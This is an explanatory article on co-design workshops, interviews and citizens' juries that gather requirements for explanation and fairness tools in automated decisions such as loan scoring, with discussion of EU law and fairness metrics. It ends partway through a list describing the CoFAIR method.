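# Co-design workshops with people affected by automated decisions, as a source of requirements for explanation and fairness tools

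## Automated decisions, explanations and the idea of designing with those affected

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to score or sort the people who apply to them. The result then determines, or helps staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Software that does this is a decision-support tool, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Co-design workshops are facilitated sessions in which people affected by these decisions help work out which reasons the tool should give them, in what form, and what evidence it should show that it treats people fairly. Researchers run these workshops to gather requirements, which are statements of what a tool must show or let people do, specific enough for a developer to build from.

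A woman applies to her bank for a loan of €5,000. A scoring model rates her application below the pass mark, and the bank refuses the loan. She is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The bank is the deploying organisation, which chose the tool, set the pass mark and is responsible for the result. The loan officer who sees the score is the professional user. The developer may be the bank's own data scientists or an outside company that sells scores.

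These parties can be far removed from each other. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet, not the operator, knew the reason for the refusal, and the customer spent years in court trying to learn it.

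### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any information about how a system works or why it reached a particular decision. One common way to sort explanations is by the question a person has in mind. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, list what, why, why not, how and what-if questions.

An invented scorecard illustrates the differences. Every applicant starts with 20 points. The model adds one point for each €100 of monthly income and four points for each year in the current job, and subtracts one point for each €50 of monthly payments on other debts. The pass mark is 60. The woman in the example earns €2,600 a month, has held her job for three years and pays €200 a month on a car, so she scores 20 + 26 + 12 − 4 = 54.

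A global explanation describes how the system works overall, which in this example means the rules in the paragraph above. A feature is an item of information that the model uses, and its feature weight is the number for how strongly, and in which direction, it moves the decision (plus four for each year in the job, for instance). A global explanation is easy to publish and check because it is the same for everybody, but the applicant still has to work out what it means for her.

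A local explanation covers one decision. For a rejected applicant, it might list the points she received on each feature beside those of a typical successful applicant, such as 12 against 24 for time in the job. This shows her where she scored lower, but not what she could do about it.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed her result. Two more years in the job would have raised her score to 62 points, and another €600 of monthly income would have raised it to exactly 60. Paying off the car would have raised it only to 58, which is still too low. A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which ones to show. The choice matters because an explanation such as "Earn €600 more" can be accurate but no help to most people.

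The bank could also show her similar cases that went the other way. For example, an applicant with her income and debts but five years in the job scores 62 and gets the loan. Such comparisons require no arithmetic and are good at revealing unfairness. For a workshop exercise, Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021), in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency*, wrote two fictional loan applications with very similar details and had the bank accept one and reject the other so that the rejection would look blatantly unfair. The drawback of showing real cases is privacy, since they belong to other customers.

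Explaining a decision is easy with a scorecard, because the points add up. With a model in which hundreds of features interact, a local explanation is usually an approximation and can give a person the wrong idea of what happened. Nakao and colleagues cite warnings that explanations can mislead people and lead them to rely too much on the AI. They also describe a tension between making an explanation true to the model, with as much as possible of what the model uses, and not overwhelming the reader. They cite earlier work that found no single right style of explanation and suggested that people judging fairness might need global and local explanations together.

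### What a refused applicant can demand under EU law

European Union law entitles people to some of this information. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 adds a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

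Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to let a bank avoid it by having a loan officer review the score. The Court of Justice narrowed this apparent loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in agreeing or ending a contract.

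That ruling left open how much the organisation has to explain, a question answered in February 2025 in the Austrian phone customer's case. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score suggesting very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

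In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

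The legal test is therefore whether an ordinary person understands the explanation. Legal drafting cannot establish that in advance, so somebody has to show explanations to ordinary people and see how they understand them.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* contains a newer right that goes further in one respect. It covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer is involved. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same thing. The law firm Cooley notes that credit is among the high-risk uses.

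It is unclear whether the refused applicant can use Article 86 in December 2026, so for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted that summer, kept that date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The lawmakers' stated reason, in the official text on EUR-Lex, was that technical standards and national authorities were late. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so read literally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* makes clear. A bank could argue that no credit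 model counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right has nothing to attach to before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which has not changed.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would have restructured Article 22. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi. The member states then agreed on their negotiating position and published it on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position. Until the institutions agree, Articles 15 and 22 remain unchanged.

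None of these articles requires the bank to tell the applicant how often it refuses people like her. She would need information about fairness to learn that.

### Fair to whom, and by what measure

A loan applicant may understand exactly why the model turned her down and still think the decision unfair. She might complain that the bank should never have looked at her nationality, or that nobody read what she wrote. These complaints are about procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reached its decision. Outcome fairness concerns the pattern of who gets loans. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, add interactional fairness, which depends on whether people understand what the system tells them and feel respected. They observe that researchers mostly measure outcomes, for which formulas exist, while there are still few standard measures of fair procedure.

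Outcome fairness can apply to individuals or to groups. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar results, so someone must decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same income but different postcodes are similar. Group fairness means equal treatment between groups, such as men and women or citizens and foreigners, and checking it requires only a count for each group. According to Luo and colleagues, AI experts mostly check group fairness, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how similar two people are. A bank can satisfy one kind of fairness and violate the other. For example, if it lowered the pass mark for foreigners until citizens and foreigners had the same approval rate, two people with identical finances could get different decisions.

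A fairness metric is a formula that turns one idea of fairness into a number computed from a model's decisions. Luo and colleagues report that 109 metrics have been proposed and more than 20 are widely used. Choosing among them is difficult because they measure different things. In lending, for example, disparate impact is one group's approval rate divided by another's, while equal opportunity holds when people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.

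Suppose 100 citizens and 50 foreigners apply for loans, and the bank could find out which of them would repay, though no real bank can.

| | Citizens | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Would repay | 70 | 25 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 56 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 30 | 25 |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 4 | 1 |
| All approvals | 60 (60%) | 21 (42%) |

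Disparate impact is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so the model fails the usual threshold of 0.8. Nakao and colleagues write that under US law a ratio below 0.8 is discrimination, which slightly overstates the rule. The threshold comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring, under which a lower ratio is evidence of adverse impact that an employer can still rebut. A second convention, which Luo and colleagues mention, allows a gap of up to 10% between groups, and the gap here is 18 percentage points. Yet the model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because a foreigner who would repay has the same 80% chance of a loan as a citizen who would repay.

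The conflict arises because 70% of the citizens would repay but only 50% of the foreigners would. Better prediction does not remove it, because even a model that approved everyone who would repay and nobody else would approve 70% of citizens and 50% of foreigners, a disparate impact of 0.71.

The bank could satisfy both measures by approving three more foreigners who will not repay. It would then approve 24 of 50 foreigners, or 48%, which would raise the ratio to 0.8 and keep equal opportunity intact. But the bank would have three more bad loans, and three more people would have debts they cannot pay. If it instead approved three more foreigners who would repay, the ratio would also reach 0.8, but equal opportunity would fail, because 92% of the foreigners who would repay would get a loan, compared with 80% of the citizens who would.

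Supporters of equal opportunity can argue that a loan which ends in default does not help the borrower, and that the bank treats good payers alike. Those who prefer disparate impact will ask why fewer foreigners would repay, because if the reason is worse jobs and earlier refusals, a metric that takes the repayment gap as given carries that disadvantage forward. In practice, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so outside an invented example the 80% figures are partly guesswork.

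More data would not settle which fairness metric to use, because the choice is a value judgement, and this is the main reason researchers give for asking the public. Luo and colleagues report that AI experts currently choose the features to check, the metric, and the fairness threshold, which is the amount of measured unfairness beyond which a system counts as unfair. The experts often apply one metric to every feature, and nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single metric. Decision subjects have almost no way to take part in these choices. Nakao and colleagues add that well-known software for testing fairness, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, is designed for experts and not for the people who receive the decisions.

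If the choice is a value judgement, engineers have no special authority over it, but that does not give loan applicants more authority than a parliament or a regulator. Applicants also stand to gain or lose from the choice. Nakao and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to rate an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even if it was biased against particular groups. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people who live with these decisions know things about them that engineers do not, and that a bank will not learn these things unless it asks.

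### From Scandinavian workplaces to loan applicants

The idea that people should help design the computer systems that affect them goes back to trade union projects in Scandinavia. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could form their own view of the systems employers were bringing into their plants. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. The projects helped unions win agreements on new technology, but the unions were still bargaining over systems that others had designed.

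The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried to involve workers earlier. Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and people who laid out newspaper pages to design tools for that work. Written system descriptions meant little to the graphic workers, so the team switched to mock-ups of plywood, cardboard and paper. The workers acted out their jobs on the mock-ups and said what was wrong. The approach came to be known as participatory design. It had a political reason, that workers should have a say in what governs their work, and a practical one, that they know the work. Wireframes, which are rough and sometimes clickable sketches of a screen, now serve many of the same purposes as the mock-ups.

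Co-design of AI tools belongs to this tradition. Stumpf and colleagues describe co-design as closely involving a few users at every stage, on an equal footing with the researchers and designers. They recommend groups of three to six so that people talk to one another. They also recommend testing the design with a wider population afterwards, because it may not suit people outside the group.

Co-design is easy to confuse with two more familiar activities, consultation and user testing. In a consultation, an organisation presents a plan, collects opinions and decides for itself what to do with them. In user testing, researchers watch whether people can operate something that already exists. A bank that consulted its customers might ask whether it should explain refusals, and they would say yes. If it tested a screen, it might learn that customers cannot find the reason for the refusal on it.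 In a co-design workshop, customers and designers work out together, before any screen exists, what customers would need to see to accept a refusal or fight it. If they settle on "show me someone like me who got the loan", a developer can use that as a requirement.

In practice the distinctions are not sharp. In their own loan workshops, for example, Stumpf and colleagues drew the wireframes themselves from what participants had said in the first session, then asked participants to comment on them in the second.

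A loan applicant also differs from a newspaper typographer, who knew the job thoroughly, expected to use the new tool every day and had a union to argue the case. The applicant may encounter the scoring model only once, will probably never see the loan officer's screen and has to bargain alone. She cannot be expected to list what is missing from a system she has never seen, so many researchers begin by asking people what they would want to know.

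## Discussion workshops, interviews and citizens' juries on what people want to know

Before any screens are designed, researchers ask people what they would want to know, usually after giving them something to react to, such as a made-up letter or a choice between three invented systems. Some hold discussion workshops, where participants also argue with each other, and some interview people one at a time. Others convene citizens' juries, in which a group chosen to resemble the population hears expert witnesses for several days and then votes.

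### Discrimination that people already recognise

Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018), in *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, worked with people who had reason to expect unfair treatment. In summer 2016 they used a recruitment firm to find 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area and divided them among five workshops. Two were for people with low incomes and no college degree, one for Black women, one for Black and mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic or Latinx men and women.

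Each workshop lasted five hours. After an icebreaker about privilege and a short introduction to algorithms, the group discussed three cases. In the first, a newspaper website showed a man advertisements for high-paying jobs and a woman advertisements for low-wage work. In the second, a search box suggested terms that stereotyped Black men and children as criminals. In the third, a restaurant map left out businesses in neighbourhoods with high crime rates. For each case, participants spent ten minutes alone deciding what they would do if they were in charge of the company's response, then presented their ideas through drawing, storytelling or any other means they liked. The researchers later interviewed 11 of the most engaged participants for about an hour each.

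Few participants had heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they immediately connected it with police stops and being followed by shop staff. One participant kept receiving advertisements for low-income loans and credit cards, never for ordinary ones, and concluded that "they've already labeled me as the low income person". Participants objected strongly to systems that judged them by their demographic group, or by what similar people had done online, instead of by their own conduct.

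Participants blamed programmers, whom they assumed to be mostly privileged white men, as well as prejudiced users and the news media. They rarely or never mentioned technical causes, such as training data that leaves some groups out. Whatever the cause, most expected the company to fix the problem and thought it could do so easily. The fixes they suggested often relied on staff checking content by hand, because they thought the systems were much smaller than they are.

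Participants also mostly dismissed small percentage differences in how a system treats people as natural imperfection, even though they cared a great deal about discrimination and belonged to groups that fairness metrics are meant to protect. Woodruff and colleagues point out that small differences can add up to large disadvantages over time. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to present fairness metrics to the public, because a gap of a few points between groups would not have alarmed these participants. Perhaps they would have reacted differently if they had seen how such gaps accumulate, but the workshops did not test that.

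The setting may have shaped some of the answers. Three of the four researchers had Google affiliations, the workshops took place in a Google building, and participants knew who was behind them. The researchers also used the term "algorithmic discrimination" instead of "fairness" because they thought people might understand fairness too narrowly as equality, and they acknowledge that this choice may have influenced what people said. In none of the three cases had someone applied for something and been turned down, so participants had little occasion to ask "why me?"

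### What people would use an explanation for

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, moved on to decisions about individuals. In late 2019 they held five workshops with 12 people each, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Recruiters sought a range of ages, incomes, education and familiarity with AI. Each three-hour workshop included a one-hour presentation about AI and its trade-offs. Groups of six then each discussed two of four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, screening job applications, scoring credit and identifying suspects by facial recognition. In every scenario an organisation had to choose among three systems, and the more accurate systems offered less explanation, less chance of appeal or less oversight.

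Participants wanted explanations for practical reasons. American participants said that people need an explanation before they can appeal, and that a good explanation might show there is no need to appeal. People with a low credit score wanted to know how to raise it. Others wanted to find errors in the data or expose discrimination in hiring. Some saw an explanation as a sign of respect. In the stroke scenario, some worried that doctors would stop learning about the disease if a machine diagnosed it without giving reasons.

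Participants also had reasons for not wanting an explanation. A driver photographed running a red light, for example, already knows the reason for the fine. Some people doubted that they would understand an explanation, and others were satisfied if someone had checked that the system worked. A few told fellow participants that the explanations those participants were asking for would not help them.

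People were afraid of being among the 5% whom a 95% accurate system gets wrong, with no way out. A German participant pointed out that if every employer used the same AI system, a person could send a thousand applications and get the same rejection each time. At present, three institutions might apply three different sets of criteria. Consistency, which engineers usually count as a benefit of automation, can leave a rejected person with nowhere else to try.

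From remarks like these, Woodruff and colleagues developed the idea of negotiability, the ability to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. It differs from correcting a mistake or improving one's record. If the bank recorded the wrong income for the refused loan applicant in the scorecard example, she can have it corrected. If the record is right, she can wait two more years and pass. But medical bills might have disrupted her finances after her child fell out of a tree, a case that an American participant raised. The data would then be right and the rules properly applied, and she would want someone to make an exception, which even a clear explanation cannot give her.

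Negotiable decisions can allow favouritism. Another American participant spoke fondly of the Old West bank manager who lends to a man because he knows the family, but an applicant whose family the manager does not know would lack that advantage. Woodruff and colleagues accept that institutions automate partly to remove this kind of inconsistency and the bias that comes with it. They leave open how a system could allow exceptions without also allowing favouritism.

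Participants thought AI was rigid and could not weigh anything intangible. This was in 2019, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and people may see AI differently now. But the wish for an exception does not depend on that belief, because the applicant needs somebody with the authority to grant one.

### What people ask before they vote on a system

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let participants decide what information they received, whereas in the workshops the researchers decided. The researchers in this study told 24 people that they were taking part in a small referendum on whether to introduce a system, gave them a ballot paper, and took their questions in two 15-minute periods. In the second period, participants also received a shortened version of the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of questions about AI systems that earlier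 researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. Comparing the two periods shows what people ask unprompted.

Half the participants voted on the AMS algorithm, and the other half on a wristband that detects falls by elderly people and tracks their sleep, movement and eating. The Austrian public employment service had commissioned the algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from features such as age, education and nationality. Job counsellors would have seen the score when choosing what support to offer, but the service put the algorithm on hold in 2021, before it went live, over privacy objections.

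| Category | Questions asked | A typical question | In the experts' list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features does it consider, and why? | Nearly all |
| System usage | 89 | How does it fit into the way the agency works now? | No |
| System context | 69 | Why do they want to introduce it? | No |
| Data | 43 | Where does the training data come from? | Yes, except whether the data are correct, representative and safe |

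The totals overstate how technical the lay participants' own questions were. Participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after they had received the experts' list, and they read some out word for word. Their unprompted questions were mostly about purpose and consequences, such as who would be responsible, whether a counsellor and a job-seeker would still have a proper conversation, and what society would gain. Schmude and colleagues conclude that explanations usually cover how a system works but not why it is being deployed.

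Questions about features were the main exception. Of the 31 that participants asked, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, and most came before anyone had seen the list. Job-seekers and counsellors wanted to know which features counted and why, much as experts do. Hardly anyone asked this about the wristband. People asked instead how to charge it and whether they could shower with it.

The votes differed as sharply. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband were for it. On the employment algorithm, five voted yes, six voted no and one declined to vote. Across both systems, people who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while people who saw low risks asked how the system worked. One standard explanation for the public is therefore hard to write, because what people want to know depends partly on how suspicious they already are.

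Participants did not always feel better informed after getting answers to their questions. Six people rated their understanding lower at the end than at the start, possibly because they now knew how much they had not considered. Nine became more confident in their vote. Some sensed that something was missing but could not say what. One person's first question was whether the researcher would have voted yes. Others saw little point in understanding a system they believed served the agency's interests and not theirs.

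Nine of the 24 participants were professionals (job counsellors, care workers and a doctor), so the question list doesn't only reflect what decision subjects want to know. Participants were also voting on whether to introduce a system, and people doing that think like citizens. Only six questions in the whole study asked how the system would handle a particular case, which is presumably what someone who has just been refused would ask first.

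The researcher gave the answers in conversation, and several participants said they appreciated this. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes earlier interviews with 30 people in Vienna about the same employment algorithm. Participants welcomed the chance to talk an explanation through, while those who had only text tended to forget it or struggled to apply it. A later project with 43 people used these findings to design an explanation.

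### What people need in order to object

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used an unwelcome official letter to study contestability, which is affected people's ability to question and challenge a decision or the system behind it.

The researchers chose a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed in 2019 for finding illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a model estimates how likely it is that the owner is letting it illegally, and city staff use the estimate to decide which reports to investigate. The pandemic kept tourists away and delayed the data collection, and Amsterdam had still not deployed the system in January 2024. Because no one had yet received a decision from it, the researchers interviewed people who might be affected by it in the future.

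All 21 participants had rented out their homes for short stays. Nine homes were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain, two in the United States and one each in Portugal, Germany and Canada. The researchers divided participants into three groups of seven, with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. In online interviews of about an hour in summer 2023, each participant read three documents. The first was a fictional news item that introduced the system. The second was a letter in the name of the participant's own city, informing them that the city had found their home to be illegally rented. The letter gave a first warning, mentioned penalties of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. The third was an information sheet about the model.

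The sheet included an explanation made of feature weights. The street code had added 3.87 to the risk, an anonymous report 2.5 and the description of the property 0.95, with smaller amounts for features such as floor area and number of rooms. This is a standard kind of local explanation, but it did not satisfy the participants. One of them wanted to know which rule they had broken, and told the researchers, "Don't give me these numbers."

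Every participant wanted first of all to know why the system had picked them out, because they thought the letter could have arrived for one of three reasons. They might have broken the rules, in which case most would accept a warning that came with evidence. They might have rented the home out with a valid licence, which is easy to show. Or they might never have rented it out, and would then have to prove that they hadn't. A street code does not show which reason applies, and nobody can change their street code. The complaint makes sense because participants needed a justification, which sets out the rule and the evidence that someone broke it, whereas the weights described only how the model had reached its estimate.

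Participants' interest in how the model worked depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not want to hear about it. Those who knew somewhat more asked about data, privacy and bias, but were unsure how the answers would help them object. Only participants with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights or how developers had built the model. They had good reason to, since a heavy weight on the street code could mean that the city polices some neighbourhoods harder than others. But only two of the 21 participants worked on AI from a fairness perspective, so this last finding is based on very few people.

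The people who receive a decision letter are seldom the ones best placed to find a flaw in the system. Participants saw this and wanted a human reviewer who would listen and who understood the system. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and who knew of similar cases. Several, including one who imagined a "small nerdy rebellion", thought that an objection to the system itself would work only if affected people acted together, because a group can spot a repeated error that looks like bad luck to one person.

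They agreed that citizens should not have to correct the system's mistakes. One wanted city staff to challenge the AI's results before any letter went out, and another suggested that the city contact the person to discuss the suspicion before issuing a warning. They thought the city should answer for the system even if a private company had built it. A few wanted compensation for time lost to a false accusation. Seven years earlier, the Bay Area participants had similarly said that technology companies should fix problems with the systems they run, whoever caused them.

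Yurrita and colleagues interviewed only people with at least a bachelor's degree, who probably find official letters easier to deal with than most. A few participants said they would never have looked at the information sheet if the interview had not required it, and some objected to the system only after reading it. Real recipients might read only the letter. If so, a linked page about the city's algorithm would do little for most people, and the reasons would have to be in the letter itself.

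### How much accuracy people would give up for an explanation

In open discussions, people can easily ask for everything without having to choose. While writing guidance on how to explain AI decisions, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wanted to know how much accuracy the public would give up for explanations. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), surveys and focus groups seemed too shallow for such a complicated subject, so the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the full results.

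The organisers picked 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants, matching the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid them £500 for five days. The jurors heard witnesses on the law and on the technology, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They then considered four scenarios and voted anonymously on which of three systems the organisation in each scenario should choose. System A was right 75% of the time, and people could follow its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85% of the time and showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

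| Scenario | Chose A (75%, full explanation) | Chose B (85%, partial) | Chose C (95%, none) | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

For strokes, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis and noted that patients rarely ask how the doctor reached it. They worried most that doctors would come to rely on the machine and lose their own skills.

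In discussing kidney transplants, one juror compared the patient to a lottery winner, who does not care in which order the balls came out. The comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney better than one the system passes over, who might care very much how the decision was made. Another juror asked who would lose out, since the data would come mostly from people healthy enough to have received a transplant. Thirteen jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three were willing to give up any accuracy for one, so asking only whether explanations matter would have overstated support for that trade-off.

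For job applications, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly across all three. Jurors doubted there is always a single best person for a job, so they found errors easier to tolerate. They also thought rejected applicants should be told how they could improve.

The offender scenario produced the most heated discussion. Choosing B over C means ten more wrong decisions in every hundred, and choosing A means twenty more, yet 28 of the 36 jurors chose A or B. Some did not believe that a computer could judge whether a person will reoffend. Others wanted a police officer to be able to discuss the decision with the offender and take remorse into account. Some of the eight who chose C thought that accuracy would protect the public.

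In a general vote at the end, no juror thought every AI decision should come with an explanation. Only one thought AI decisions should come with an explanation where a human would not normally give one. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket right to an explanation may not match what citizens prefer or what is good for them, and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields.

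That conclusion depends heavily on how the organisers set up the choice. The ICO acknowledges that critics call it a false dichotomy, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. van der Veer and colleagues add that in some problems a simple model does about as well as a complex one. If a bank's scorecard predicts repayment as well as a neural network, the juries' conclusion does not justify keeping the reasons secret. The ICO also concedes that the organisers may have overstated the accuracy of some systems and that they left out how such systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions. The medical scenarios included witnesses close to patients, such as someone waiting for a kidney. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses were people who would use the system, so jurors never heard from a rejected applicant.

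The international workshops of 2019 partly support the jury findings, since participants also put accuracy first in the stroke scenario and often wanted explanations or appeals in other scenarios. But Woodruff and colleagues modelled their scenarios and their three-way choice on the British juries, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. A few workshop participants preferred the less accurate system because nobody would trust it completely, so a decision would be easier to overturn. This argument does not appear in the published jury results.

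A large public survey on the same trade-off would be a useful comparison for these 36 votes. The organisers matched their jurors to a survey of 2,074 adults on attitudes to AI, commissioned by the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, but it asked how comfortable people were with automation without human intervention as systems become more accurate. About 64% were not very or not at all comfortable, and 26% were fairly or very comfortable. Because of the matching, 23 of the 36 jurors had also said that they were uncomfortable. Yet only five jurors voted against the unexplained system for strokes, so at least 18 of those 23 must have chosen it.

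The two results are compatible, since a person can dislike the idea of removing humans in general and still want the most accurate diagnosis. But a general question about comfort is a poor guide to what people choose in a particular case. A survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues discuss has a similar limitation. In it, 88% preferred AI that can be explained, but nobody asked the physicians what they would give up for it. A survey that included this question could show whether the jury results hold beyond 36 people, though most respondents would lack the jurors' five days of preparation.

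According to HERC, a health data research centre, the jurors met policymakers in May 2019 to discuss their conclusions, and the ICO used the results in its guidance. The ICO mainly learned that no single explanation suits every decision, and it proposed giving organisations a list of explanation types to choose from. It had also shown the results to people who build, buy and supervise AI systems, who generally found the jurors' wishes modest and achievable. Some said that organisations blame technical difficulty when the real obstacle is cost.

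### Which needs recur and which depend on the decision

When a decision went against them, people wanted a reason that applied to their own case and that they could act on. The holiday landlords wanted it to help them decide whether to object. People in the international workshops and the juries also wanted it to help them do better next time. The wish for a human to be involved was almost as common. Some wanted a person to check the machine, some wanted a sympathetic listener, and some wanted an exception to the rules. Adding "contact a member of staff" to a refusal letter may meet none of these wishes if the staff member cannot change the decision.

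People also wanted to know who is responsible, whether they were Californians discussing search engines, Austrians discussing job-seekers or landlords discussing a city council. This is fairly good evidence that the need is shared, because the three groups of researchers used different methods and studied different systems.

How much people want an explanation rather than a correct result depends on the decision. The ICO's juries and discussions with industry suggested that several circumstances matter, including how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the factors behind it, how much room there is for bias, and whether the data come from scientific measurement or from social life. Participants in the international workshops added whether a person gets only one chance. They also noticed that it depends on who is asking, since an applicant may want reasons while the hiring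 manager wants accuracy.

By most of these standards, a loan application is like a job application. There is usually time to reflect, the applicant can change some of her finances, lenders have a history of bias, and she can apply again elsewhere. But the juries never voted on credit, and the participants who discussed it in the international workshops saw arguments both ways. One British participant first thought credit scoring was so clear-cut that accuracy should come first, but then reflected that an unexplained refusal could affect the rest of one's life, which made the reasons more important than for a job interview.

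The amount of technical detail that people want depends less on the decision than on what they know and whether they trust the organisation. This variation is the hardest for a designer to handle, because the bank knows neither of these things about the person who opens the letter. The landlords suggested putting a short, plain answer first and the detail further down for those who want it.

### From a stated need to something a developer can build

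"Tell me why you refused me" is a need, but it is not yet specific enough to be a requirement. A developer still has to decide how many features to list, in what order and in what words, whether to show their weights, and which counterfactuals to include. Even "partial explanation", which 36 people voted on after days of preparation, could be implemented in many ways, so two banks could both follow the juries' findings faithfully and send very different letters.

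People also cannot ask for things they do not know exist. Participants in Vienna said that the experts' question list was very useful because it contained points they had not thought of. The Bay Area participants did not ask for approval rates by group, but such figures might still be useful to them. Requirements based only on what people mention unprompted would miss both the experts' points and these figures.

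None of these researchers tested whether people would be better off if they got what they asked for. Schmude and colleagues came closest by answering participants' questions on the spot, but they measured understanding by asking participants to rate their own. A drop in that rating could mean that an explanation confused someone or that it corrected their overconfidence. The landlords said that they needed reasons, a reviewer and a knowledgeable ally, but none of them had a real case at stake. An experiment would be needed to show whether people who receive the reasons they asked for catch more errors or win more appeals.

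An applicant who was refused a loan can say with confidence that she wants to know why. If she is shown both points for each feature and the file of a similar person who got the loan, she can say much better which she prefers.

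## Design workshops on loan decisions

Stumpf and colleagues developed CoFAIR (Co-designing Fair AI InteRactions), a design method that gives people something concrete to respond to. Loan applicants first discuss a few invented cases, and some weeks later they criticise a rough version of the tool. The researchers first tried the method with 12 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which led to an interface for inspecting a bank's scoring model. Nakao and colleagues give a reason for each panel of the interface, so a reader can trace workshop requests to the final design and see where the researchers filled gaps themselves.

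### The steps of CoFAIR

Advice on building responsible AI is plentiful but vague. For example, Microsoft's guidelines include the instruction to "make clear why the system did what it did", but a designer at a bank still has to decide what to put on the screen. Stumpf and colleagues wanted a procedure that results in a screen design.

It begins with recruiting three to six people who would use the tool. They need no technical knowledge, but they should roughly resemble the wider group of users in background. People with different tasks, such as loan applicants and loan officers, meet separately. The work then has four stages:

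1. **User research.** Participants describe their experience of the subject, where they run into trouble and what they need. The researchers write this up as a list of requirements or as personas, which are invented characters who stand for typical users.
2. **Design.** Participants work through a real or invented case and say what they would look for and what the system should tell them. They then help decide how this should look, for instance by sketching. Many are too timid to sketch without help.
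3. **Prototype test.** Between sessions a designer turns the ideas into a paper model or a clickable wireframe. Participants try it on another case and suggest improvements.
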